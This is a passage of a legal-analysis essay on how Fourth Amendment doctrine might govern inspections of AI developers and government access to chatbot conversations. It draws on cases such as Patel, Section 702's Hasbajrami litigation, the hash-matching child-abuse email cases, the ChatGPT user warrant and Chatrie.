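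The First Circuit reached the opposite result for lobster boats in *Thompson v. Wilson*, decided in November 2025. It upheld Maine's requirement that boats carry a tracker recording their position every minute while in the water, including on private trips. The requirement was meant partly to help protect North Atlantic right whales from fishing lines. Frank Thompson, the lobsterman who appealed, argued that the state could have used less intrusive tracking. The court replied that the necessity condition concerns whether the state needs to search without a warrant, and does not require the least intrusive method. Noyes (2025), in *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*, quotes the court's description of the searches as "non-discretionary across the industry". *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (ABC News, 2026) reports that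 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2026, which leaves the First Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

Thompson had conceded in the trial court that lobstering is closely regulated, and the First Circuit would not let him withdraw the concession. That concession probably hurt his case more than anything else. Once a court treats a business as closely regulated, the government can monitor it minute by minute without a warrant or suspicion, and the arguments about intrusiveness that succeeded in *Carpenter* are much weaker.

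### Is AI closely regulated?

AI development probably doesn't yet count as a closely regulated industry. The Fifth Circuit's factors are the history of warrantless searches in the industry, how extensive the regulation is, whether other states have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated. AI development has essentially no history of warrantless inspection. The government could use the argument from *Burger* that a new business is a branch of an old one, but the obvious older business is software, and software companies aren't subject to unannounced inspections either.

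Danger is the factor that most favors the government. Hotels could not be called intrinsically dangerous, but a government lawyer could quote AI developers' own warnings about their most capable models. Danger would still not be enough on its own in the circuits that treat it as only one factor. The Eighth Circuit appears to require it, which only makes the test harder to meet.

*Burger* allows a regulatory scheme to be new, but if Congress passed a law declaring the AI industry closely regulated, and the law mainly created an inspection power, that power would appear to be its own justification. Los Angeles did not argue that its register ordinance made hotels closely regulated, and Sotomayor called that wise. Congress would do better to create a scheme of licences, safety standards and reporting duties, and to have it in force for some years before anyone relied on warrantless entry. Even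 then, the licence alone would not justify warrantless inspections. A federal appeals court revived a claim that a state had unconstitutionally made licensees give up their Fourth Amendment rights under an animal-welfare licensing law, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center.

Whether a business counts as closely regulated depends heavily on how narrowly a court defines its industry. Elrod insisted on asking about charter boats rather than fishing in general, and an earlier Fifth Circuit case suggested that doctors who prescribe controlled drugs might be closely regulated even though medicine as a whole is not. A narrow definition usually helps the business, but here it could help the government. "AI" covers so much of the economy that a court would not accept it as a single closely regulated industry. "Companies training the most capable models" is a much smaller group,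 and there is at least an arguable case for treating it like mining.

Cloud computing is a weaker candidate for this exception. A cloud provider rents machines to strangers, much as a hotel rents rooms, and some customers will misuse them. The majority in *Patel* said that hotels, like nearly every other business, can be misused, and still refused to treat them as closely regulated. It cited a brief Google had filed in the case for the point that almost any business would qualify if general regulation were enough. A rule aimed only at the largest computing clusters would have better prospects. Customer-identification rules for computing may not need this exception if the bank-records cases cover them.

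### Inspectors inside an AI company

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for the companies that build the most capable models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Suppose Congress enacted these requirements and let the evaluators read a developer's safety records without its consent.

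If the government sent evaluators into an AI developer's offices, a court would very likely treat the visit as a government search. Under *See* and *Barlow's*, the Fourth Amendment protects offices as well as homes. Hiring private evaluators wouldn't help, since the railways in *Skinner* were private too. The purpose looks regulatory, because the evaluators would be checking whether a model is dangerous, not gathering evidence against an employee. So a law authorizing these inspections would need either warrants of the kind in *Camara*, issued on neutral grounds such as the size of a training run, or pre-compliance review.

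Review would not be hard to provide. The law could list what evaluators may see, such as test results, incident reports and risk assessments, and let the developer contest a demand before any fine. If evaluators feared that somebody would delete a file during the dispute, an order to preserve it would serve the same purpose as guarding the hotel register. Delay matters when a model is about to be released, but the law could set a short deadline for the hearing. The closely-regulated label therefore matters less for AI inspections than it might seem, because a government that can accept an occasional objection doesn't need it.

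Permanent evaluators raise a problem that the register cases don't, because someone with a desk in the lab may see source code, staff messages and trade secrets every day, whereas an officer with a subpoena asks for one set of records. The developer would need to be able to challenge the terms of access as well as individual demands. If a court did accept frontier AI as closely regulated, the *Burger* conditions would still limit access. The government could easily show a substantial interest. Necessity would be harder to show for documents, because the Court in *Patel* rejected the argument that owners would falsify their records if they had time. It might be easier to show for tests of a running system, because a developer with notice could change how the system behaves. Whether the inspections were certain and regular enough would depend on how the statute was drafted. An inspection before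 each major model starts training, on a fixed list of subjects, resembles the regular visits to mines, while a power to look at anything at any time resembles the Los Angeles ordinance.

Six companies accepted an arrangement in December 2026 that avoids nearly all of this. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under voluntary commitments to the White House. A company that invites an auditor in has consented, so it has no Fourth Amendment complaint about what the auditor reads within the terms of the invitation. However, the company can withdraw its consent. Consent also has to be voluntary, and if the government threatened a company that wanted to withdraw, a court might have to decide whether the company still consented to the audits.

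### The company's privacy and the user's

The businesses that won these cases were defending their own records. In *Patel* the plaintiffs were motel owners, and no guest was a party. The appeals court had reasoned that the register was the hotel's private property and that the hotel could keep others from reading it. Data Protection Report (2019) notes that the Airbnb ruling likewise protected the platforms' privacy, not their users'. New York argued that Airbnb had no privacy interest in data about other people, but the judge thought a platform had very good reasons to keep that information to itself, according to *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC's Demands for Airbnb Customer Records* on Eric Goldman's blog.

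Pre-compliance review lets an AI company object to a government demand, but if it doesn't, its users may never hear about the demand. The Court in *Barlow's* expected most businesses to cooperate, and an AI company that depends on the government's goodwill has more reason than most to do so. By consenting, the company waives its own claim, but it can't waive any right that belongs to its users. Whether users have such a right depends on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

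Reading the results of a safety test affects only the developer's interests. But an evaluator checking whether a company catches dangerous users will want to read some of the conversations its software flagged and some it missed. The inspection then becomes a search of what private people wrote, and if those people have rights of their own, neither the company's consent nor the junkyard cases would be enough to justify it.

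## Section 702: collecting messages for foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the closest American precedent for a law on reading chatbot conversations. It lets intelligence agencies require American firms to hand over the emails, calls and other messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The official estimate for 2025 was 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report from the website anoni.net. Congress let the statute expire in June 2026, but the collection continues under an earlier court approval.

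### How the collection works

Under FISA, which Congress passed in 1978, the government needed a separate order for each target. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, officials complained that this was too slow. FISA also covered emails between two foreigners abroad if they were stored on a server in the United States, even though it did not cover a phone call between the same people. President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency (NSA) collect some international communications without court orders. The press revealed part of this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress enacted Section 702.

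The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019), an appeal in a terrorism case, contains the fullest public description of the programme by a court. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification that sets out the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures the agencies will follow. If the court finds that the procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, it approves them for up to a year. Much like a judge who approves inspections of a whole neighbourhood under *Camara*, the court approves the programme without ruling on individual targets.

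An NSA analyst then picks a target and enters a "selector", usually an email address or phone number. The analyst must reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner outside the United States, but doesn't need probable cause to think the target is a spy or a terrorist. The agencies may not target anyone in the United States or any American abroad, and they may not target a foreigner to read a particular American's messages. Permanent residents count as Americans under these rules.

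The government collects the messages in two ways. Under PRISM, the FBI sends selectors, such as email addresses, to internet companies, which turn over the messages those accounts send and receive. Under upstream collection, the NSA gets traffic from the firms that run the main internet cables, so it can reach targets who use foreign email providers.

The agencies also collect emails that Americans send to a target, which they call incidental collection. Under "minimisation" rules, they must destroy Americans' messages that have no intelligence value and are not evidence of a crime, and they must usually hide Americans' names in reports. An official oversight board found in 2014 that analysts rarely destroyed such messages in practice.

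In the last step, the query, an agent searches the stored messages for a name or email address. It may belong to an American, and critics call these queries "backdoor searches". The FBI counted 119,383 queries about Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, warned that the bureau does not track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

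### Messages that only mentioned a target

The NSA's upstream collection used to include messages "about" a target, meaning messages between two other people that contained the target's email address or another selector. To find them, the NSA's equipment had to check the contents of traffic from people who were not targets. This part of Section 702 most resembles a scanner for chatbot prompts, although it looked for specific selectors, while a prompt scanner would have to judge what a person meant.

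The equipment also collected messages in bundles. If one email in a bundle mentioned a selector, the NSA received the whole bundle, including some emails between people inside the United States. In October 2011 the surveillance court found that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year this way, and that its rules for handling them violated the Fourth Amendment. The NSA tightened the rules and barred its analysts from searching upstream data for Americans.

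In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been breaking that ban far more often than it had disclosed. Judge Rosemary Collyer, who was reviewing the yearly certification, called this "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue" and delayed the renewal. In spring 2017 the NSA stopped "about" collection, and she approved the rest of the programme. In 2024 Congress removed the option of restarting "about" collection.

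The NSA ended "about" collection because it couldn't follow its own rules and had to go back each year to a judge who could refuse approval. No court had held that the practice was unconstitutional in itself. The Second Circuit never considered it, since none of the evidence against Hasbajrami came from it.

### Why no warrant is needed for foreigners

The government can't justify any of this simply by invoking national security. In 1971 prosecutors in Michigan were trying three men for a conspiracy that included the bombing of a CIA office in Ann Arbor. The attorney general had approved wiretaps without a warrant, and the government argued that the president had the power to do this to protect the country. Judge Damon Keith disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld him in *United States v. U.S. District Court* (1972), known as the *Keith* case. The Court held that domestic surveillance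 needs a warrant even when its purpose is national security, and rejected the argument that such matters are "too subtle and complex for judicial evaluation". But it said Congress could set different warrant standards for domestic security than for ordinary crime, and it left open what the rule should be for foreign powers and their agents.

Three federal appeals courts soon answered the open question in the government's favour, recognising a foreign-intelligence exception to the warrant requirement. In the Fourth Circuit's case, agents had listened without a warrant to a Vietnamese man living in the United States who was trying to send classified information to Vietnam. The court reasoned that countering foreign threats requires stealth, speed and secrecy, and that having to get a warrant would undermine all three. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the exception.

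*In re Directives* (2008) applied the exception to the bulk orders that came just before Section 702. Yahoo had refused to comply with orders under a temporary 2007 law, and it took its case to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the surveillance court. The judges let Yahoo argue on behalf of its customers because the statute allowed a company to challenge the legality of an order. The motel owners in *Patel* had not argued on behalf of their guests. The judges ruled against Yahoo after asking about the programmatic purpose, a test they borrowed from the special-needs cases. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) reports that they found the purpose went well beyond ordinary law enforcement and that a warrant would very probably hinder the collection of time-sensitive information.

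The government had also assured those judges that it kept no database of the messages it collected incidentally from Americans. It could not give that assurance about Section 702, so there is good reason not to read *In re Directives* as approving the later queries.

The Second Circuit upheld the collection itself without needing the exception. It relied on *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), in which American drug agents and Mexican police searched a suspected smuggler's properties in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect him, because he was a Mexican citizen and resident with no voluntary attachment to the United States, and the search took place in Mexico. Hasbajrami's lawyers objected that Section 702 collection happens in the United States. The Second Circuit replied that the Amendment has protected people's privacy rather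 than places since *Katz*, so the location of the equipment gives a foreigner abroad no rights. It limited that reasoning to messages the government collects at about the time people send them.

### One man's emails

Agron Hasbajrami was a permanent resident who had exchanged emails with a man abroad who he believed belonged to a terrorist group. FBI agents arrested him in September 2011 as he boarded a flight to Turkey with a tent, boots and cold-weather gear in his luggage. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years. In 2014 the government admitted that it had not told him some of its evidence came from Section 702. A judge let him withdraw the plea but refused to suppress the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again on condition that he could appeal.

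In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the incidental collection. Police with a lawful wiretap on one person don't need a second warrant for everyone who calls him, and the court applied the same rule to a foreign target's correspondents. It was more troubled by the queries, and pointed to *Riley v. California* (2014), where the Supreme Court required a warrant to search a phone that police had lawfully seized. By 2011, Section 702 was bringing in nearly 250 million emails a year. If agents could search such a database for anyone they were curious about, the court wrote, a query would start to look "more like a general warrant". It held that a query is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must itself be reasonable, and it sent the case back for a judge to find out what queries agents had run.

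In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2025), Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that the queries had required a warrant. She accepted that they served a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement, but the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered its work, and agents had run the queries over many months without urgency. She also found that the queries would have been unreasonable even if the exception to the warrant requirement had applied. She still let the evidence stand because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith.

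DeArcy Hall's ruling is the first of its kind, and the surveillance court disagrees with it. CSIS's *Section 702*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that that court has held four times that a query is not a separate event. CSIS argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully owns, and compares a query to the FBI getting a tax-fraud suspect's returns from the tax authority. But Hasbajrami was writing to a man abroad, not to the government as a taxpayer does. For crimes unrelated to tax, a federal statute also generally requires prosecutors to get a judge's order before seeing a return. Some commentators have the opposite concern about DeArcy Hall's approach, according to the Congressional Research Service. They say the government could easily avoid the warrant next time by claiming urgency.

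The Second Circuit heard argument in a second appeal in April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that supports Hasbajrami. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### An expired law still in use

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 30 April and then, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported, to 12 June. Congress failed to pass a third extension. Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

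The collection continued because the law lets existing orders run until they expire. The surveillance court approved a new certification on 17 March 2026, so the Brennan Center calculates that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). After that, the agencies would generally have to go back to getting individual orders based on probable cause for each target.

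In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described as a way to act before a new Democratic majority could reform the programme. More than 25 civil society groups objected and called for a warrant requirement for queries about Americans. The matter was still unresolved on 18 November. The March approval remains secret, although Wyden's Senate office has said that the opinion reveals abuses of Americans' rights.

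### Foreign users and American ones

Suppose Congress copied Section 702 for AI, with yearly court approval and minimisation rules, and had the government scan every prompt typed in the United States for signs of a planned attack. The procedures would help show that the scanning was reasonable, but the program would lack Section 702's legal basis. The users would be in the United States, so *Verdugo-Urquidez* would not apply. The government also couldn't call the collection incidental, because it would not already be lawfully reading a foreign target's messages. The remaining precedent is *Keith*, in which the government needed a warrant even though it feared bombings.

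The government's best argument would be that getting a warrant is impossible, not just slow, because scanning is meant to find people it hasn't yet identified. That is a stronger claim of necessity than the one that failed in Hasbajrami's case, where agents knew whom they were looking for. But it doesn't show that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and the appeals courts built the foreign-intelligence exception around such targets. A court would probably require the government to rely on the special-needs doctrine instead.

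A rule for monitoring foreigners abroad who use American AI systems would be much easier to defend legally, and Section 702 may already authorize some of that monitoring. The 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help, and chatbot providers are probably among them, so the NSA could probably demand a foreign target's conversations today. Collecting prompts is in one way easier to justify than collecting email, because a chatbot conversation usually involves only one person and collecting it exposes fewer Americans.

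The Second Circuit addressed messages collected as people send them, not stored records such as a company's log of last year's prompts. Someone would also have to determine which users are foreign. An American who routes his traffic through another country may look like a foreigner, while a foreign student in Ohio has Fourth Amendment rights. In Hasbajrami's case, the NSA mistook an American's account for a foreigner's and collected from it for about two weeks. The Second Circuit found the mistake harmless and declined to say whether the government may presume that an unidentified user is foreign. A rule covering millions of AI accounts would have to settle that question. Searching any resulting log for an American's name would also raise the query problem.

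## Email scanning for child abuse images: when a company's search is the government's

A company that receives a Section 702 order must comply. Responsibility for a search is less clear when no law requires it but the government plainly wants it. Since about 2010, American judges have decided many such cases, mostly about companies such as Google, Yahoo and AOL that scan email and stored files for images of child sexual abuse. These cases are the best available guide to how courts would treat an AI company that checks conversations for danger.

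### From upload to police

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) describes how Google scans files by hash matching. A trained employee or contractor first looks at an image or video and decides that it shows child sexual abuse. Software then computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that serves as a digital fingerprint, and Google adds the hash to a database. When users upload files, Google computes their hashes and checks them against the database.

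Park's 2025 Columbia Law Review article, *Digital Dog Sniffers*, distinguishes two kinds of hashing. Hard hashing finds only exact copies, so a slight crop defeats it. Fuzzy hashing, which Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA tool relies on, also finds copies that someone has cropped, compressed or recoloured.

Google chooses to do all this, but federal law applies once it finds something. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of child abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that Congress established in 1984. For the largest services, knowingly failing to report carries a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes. But the same section does not require providers to monitor anyone or to "affirmatively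 search, screen, or scan". The Center passes reports on to the police. It received more than 36 million in 2023, and over 90% of them came from Facebook, Instagram, Google, WhatsApp and Snapchat.

In October 2020 Google's software flagged videos that Stephen Johnson had uploaded to Google Drive, and Google sent the Center nineteen reports covering about 220 files. Nobody at Google had looked at the files, and the Center's computers forwarded them without anyone there looking either. A Washington detective opened three or four without a warrant. A prosecutor then told him to apply for one, but the magistrate judge refused to sign the warrant because he thought the detective didn't need one. The trial judge later thought that opening the files without a warrant might have been unconstitutional.

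### Permitted but not ordered

The main Supreme Court authority on private searches that the government encourages is *Skinner*, which shows that the government can be responsible for a search it didn't order. Some of the railway tests in that case were compulsory, but railways could choose whether to test a worker who broke a safety rule. The Court rejected the government's argument that a railway that chose to test was acting on its own initiative, because the rules did so much to promote the tests. They overrode state laws and union contracts that stood in the way, and they gave the federal railway agency a right to the results and some of the samples. Railways could not bargain away their power to test, and they had to take a worker who refused off safety-related duties. The Court called these "clear indices of the Government's encouragement, endorsement, and participation".

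The Court did not say how many of these features are necessary, and lower courts have developed their own tests. According to Park, most federal appeals courts consider two main factors: whether the government knew about the search and acquiesced in it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or to serve its own purposes. The Eighth Circuit also considers whether the government asked for the search. The First Circuit looks at how much control the government had. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in a unanimous February 2026 decision about a Google user named Rauch Sharak, weighed all the circumstances together.

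The choice of test has made no difference so far. Every federal appeals court to decide the question has held that a provider scanning for child abuse images acts privately. Judges rely on the companies' own motives and on the statute, which says that nobody has to scan. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit observed that people would probably stop using Google's services if the services became known as a safe haven for such images. Other courts have said that a company doesn't become a government agent just by sharing the government's wish to get rid of the images.

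The email system shares some features with the railway rules. The government plainly wants the results, and Congress wrote an exception into the privacy statute so that companies could hand them over. But Google could stop scanning without breaking any law, whereas a railway could not even promise its union that it would stop testing. That seems a good reason to treat the two differently, though a legislature could easily remove it.

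### Is the Center part of the government?

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email and all four images to the Center, where an analyst opened everything. The Tenth Circuit held that the Center was a governmental entity or at least a government agent. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that Congress had given the Center duties and powers that no ordinary charity has. Providers must report to it, it must forward reports to federal police, and its staff may knowingly receive and view images that would be illegal for other people to possess. The analyst had also gone further than AOL by opening the email and the other three attachments, which might have contained something private and innocent.

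No other federal appeals court has squarely ruled on the Center's status, although the Ninth Circuit has said there is "good reason" to think it governmental. The answer affects many cases. If the Center is private, its analysts can open any file they receive and the police can then view it, but if it is governmental, its analysts face the same limits as a detective. A law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users to a new nonprofit clearing house would raise the same question, and Gorsuch's reasoning suggests that nonprofit status would matter little if Congress gave the clearing house similar powers.

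### Opening a file that nobody has looked at

Under the private search doctrine, the government may repeat a private party's search without a warrant but may not expand it. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents, who inspected the bags again. The Supreme Court held that the agents' inspection was not a search, because there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance was in the package". In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received someone else's films by mistake. Its employees read the explicit labels on the boxes and held a film up to the light but could not see anything. FBI agents then viewed the films with a projector, and the Court held that this expanded the private search and required a warrant.

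Courts disagree about which case an unopened hash match resembles. The match shows that the user's file is a copy of one somebody has already judged illegal, but nobody has looked at the user's copy.

The Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) that police may open such a file without a warrant, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the 1976 bank-records case of the same name. Both courts relied on the accuracy of hash matching, and the Sixth Circuit cited a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different files sharing a hash at less than one in a billion. The Eleventh Circuit reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026). Judge Kevin Newsom rejected the comparison with the film labels because software calculates a hash from the file's own data, while a label is only somebody's description.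 He also argued that the question is which files the company's search covered, not how closely the company examined them.

The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant before police open matched files that nobody at the company has viewed. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer opened four email attachments that nobody at Google had viewed and described them in detail in warrant applications. The court reasoned that he had learned something Google didn't know. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit noted that Google keeps only the hash of an illegal image, so after a match it can't say what the picture shows or how many children are in it. The court also stressed that the file a Google employee once viewed had belonged to a different user. In the Fourth Circuit's *Lowers*, Google had matched 156 files and opened 31 of them, and a detective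 later opened at least three of the rest. The court refused to presume that the matching was reliable, because the government had offered no evidence of how often Google's software or its reviewers make mistakes.

The argument from accuracy is strong for exact copies. But Newsom went too far when he wrote that a hash "is the content", since nobody can tell from 32 characters what a picture shows. A match also makes it nearly certain only that two files are identical, and the first reviewer may still have misjudged the original. On balance, the courts that require a warrant seem to have the better reading of *Walter*.

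Their rule also does little to hinder the police. An appeals court decision quoted by Devin's Digest (2026), a legal blog, held that a hash match with known material is enough for probable cause even if officers haven't seen the files. Defendants who win the argument may gain nothing from it. The Fourth Circuit held the search of Lowers's files unconstitutional but upheld his conviction, because the evidence against him had turned up months later and through several intervening events.

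The D.C. Circuit upheld Johnson's conviction on other grounds, without taking a side. Google's video tool also flags altered copies and videos that contain only part of a known one, and the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match. In *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), a man asked the U.S. Supreme Court to settle the question after police opened a Snapchat video that software had matched. The justices scheduled his petition for discussion on 28 September. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argued that a win would not help him, because the files on his phone would still be evidence.

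### What police could read in a flagged conversation

AI companies that enforce their own usage policies commonly use classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to estimate whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. Staff may then read some of the flagged conversations. Under the reasoning in the email cases, this is a private search, and the company has its own motive for it, since a firm whose chatbot helped to plan a massacre would lose customers and face lawsuits.

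It is harder to say what the police may do with a report. Under *Jacobsen*, officers may read a conversation that an employee has already read. If only a classifier has flagged it, even the courts most favourable to the police offer little support for reading it without a warrant. A hash match leads back to a person who looked at an identical file, but a classifier's flag means only that the text resembles others, and quite possibly nobody has ever seen it before. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search can count if no human was involved at any stage. Police would be wise to get a warrant before reading such a conversation, but the flag alone might not give them probable cause if the classifier often makes mistakes.

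It also matters how much the company sends. If an employee reads one alarming chat and the company gives the police the user's whole history, *Ackerman* suggests that officers would need a warrant to read the rest. The Eleventh Circuit has held that an agent could not watch a video without a warrant when the private finder had never played it, but also that a private search of one box on a shrink-wrapped pallet let agents open the other twelve without one. A chat history seems closer to the videos, since one chat may be about a rash and the next about a tax return. A company is safer sending only what its staff have read.

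The government would probably also argue that users gave up their privacy when they accepted a policy that warned them of monitoring. The Fourth Circuit rejected that argument for Google Drive, holding that Google's warning reduced the user's expectation of privacy but did not end it. Judge Raymond Randolph, writing separately in the D.C. Circuit, would have accepted the argument. He also distinguished *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* because phones generate location data automatically, whereas Johnson decided to upload his files. People also decide to type prompts, so his reasoning could extend to chatbots. But he relied as well on the special treatment that Congress has given to child abuse images, and Congress has no comparable rule for most of what people tell a chatbot.

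### Pressure short of an order

The more the government does to make a company scan, the more the scanning resembles the testing in *Skinner*. No court has applied that case to an AI company, so the following are predictions.

If a company needed a licence to operate, a licence condition requiring it to scan would probably make the scanning a government search, just as a direct order would, because the company could refuse only by closing.

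It is less clear whether scanning would be state action under a safe harbour law, which would protect AI companies from lawsuits over what their users do if the companies scanned conversations. The railway rules also removed legal obstacles to testing, but the Court relied on several other features as well. A company that could survive without the protection would probably remain a private searcher. The case for state action would be much stronger if the lawsuits could ruin any company that didn't scan. It would be stronger still if the law also entitled an agency to the results and barred companies from promising their users privacy, because it would then closely resemble the railway rules.

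Informal threats are difficult mainly because they are hard to prove. An official who privately told a company to scan or face an investigation would be giving the kind of encouragement *Skinner* describes. But users rarely learn of such calls, and Rauch Sharak, as the defendant, had the burden of showing that Google had acted for the government. Public speeches urging companies to do more would probably not be enough. A police request to look through one named person's conversations is much easier to classify, since the company would be searching at the request of the police.

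### Does a duty to report become a duty to search?

Defenders of the email system say a duty to report is sound as long as there is no duty to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a 2022 decision that Park quotes, the court wrote, "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." The duty applies only to what a company already knows, and the company decides whether to look. Randolph compared the reporting duty to misprision, the old crime of concealing somebody else's felony.

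By leaving the scanning voluntary, Congress also made the evidence much easier to use in court. If providers were government agents, their scanning would need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. The special-needs doctrine would be a poor fit, because the providers' reports go to the police, as the Charleston hospital's did in *Ferguson*.

Critics reply that heavy liability can leave companies with little real choice about scanning. Park examined the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would have made online services report sales of fentanyl, methamphetamine and counterfeit drugs directly to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The bill copied the statement that nobody had to scan, but it also said that a provider could not "deliberately blind itself" to readily apparent violations. Park argued that companies would have run large automated searches to protect themselves, and that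 software is much worse at recognising drug deals than at recognising known images, because the meaning of the words depends on context. Park still expected courts to treat the companies as private. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in July 2023, and it expired in January 2025 without a full Senate vote.

The criticism is weak against section 2258A, which fines companies that know about illegal images and don't report them. A company that never scans has little to report and is unlikely to be fined, so the law may even discourage some companies from looking. The criticism would be much stronger against a law that made an AI company liable for every threat it should have noticed. The company's only safe course would be to check everything, and a court applying *Skinner* would have good reason to ask whether it could realistically refuse to search. The ban on deliberate blindness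 falls somewhere in between, and the strength of the criticism there might depend on the size of the penalty.

Even then, judges may be slow to accept the argument, because a ruling that liability had turned scanning into a government search would give defendants in child abuse cases a new ground for challenging the reports against them.

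## Warrants for ChatGPT conversations: are prompts protected?

In the email cases, a company searched its users' files and then told the authorities. Investigators can also start with something a person typed and make the company identify that person. Federal investigators did this with OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, in September 2025.

An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent was chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites for child abuse material, whom the agent knew only by a username. The man mentioned using ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts and the answers, which had nothing to do with the crimes. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors then obtained a warrant in Maine that identified the user by these exchanges. The Congressional Research Service reports that it required OpenAI to disclose his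 names, account credentials, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying details for April 2025. According to Pfefferkorn's Stanford commentary, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the government also asked for his payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. Forbes, which found the case, called this the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

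The ChatGPT warrant looks like a reverse warrant, which requires a company to identify users who match a description, because the agents could not name anyone. But Pfefferkorn thinks it was properly narrow. The agents already had good evidence against one person, and it was very unlikely that two accounts had entered the same prompt and received the same long answers. By contrast, a warrant for everybody who googled a burned house's address might identify the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and somebody delivering pizza.

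If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a similar one, and the worry is that later warrants could require it to do so. Its policy requires demands to identify the accounts unambiguously, which would rule out most reverse warrants, but OpenAI could change that policy.

No court had to decide whether the investigators needed a warrant, because they got one. The best guide to that question is a Supreme Court case about a bank robbery.

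### Nineteen phones near a credit union

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed only that he had come from behind a church and seemed to be talking on a phone. Police got a geofence warrant, which makes a company disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. It worked in three steps:

1. Google gave police an hour of location data, without names, for the 19 users whose phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union.
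2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the police had conducted a search when they acquired Location History data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. Location History placed a phone within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes and could estimate which floor it was on. Its data was much more precise than the records in *Carpenter*.

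The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that, as in *Kyllo*, the quantity of information does not matter. A time limit also does little to protect people when police can choose any two hours from a complete record. She also asked whether, if six hours were exempt, an officer could take six hours in the morning and another six after lunch.

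The government also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that because only about a third of Google's account holders had turned Location History on, those who did had chosen to share their movements. The Court answered that Google prompted users repeatedly, often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service, and did not explain how closely it would track them. More broadly, the Court said that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or uploading a photo, requires them to choose a service and give data to a company, and that people do not lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

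Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property. He thought Chatrie's location history was one of the "effects" that the Amendment protects, because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it. Kagan came close to this view when she called the data a "personal journal" and compared it to emails, documents and calendars that people keep on Google's servers.

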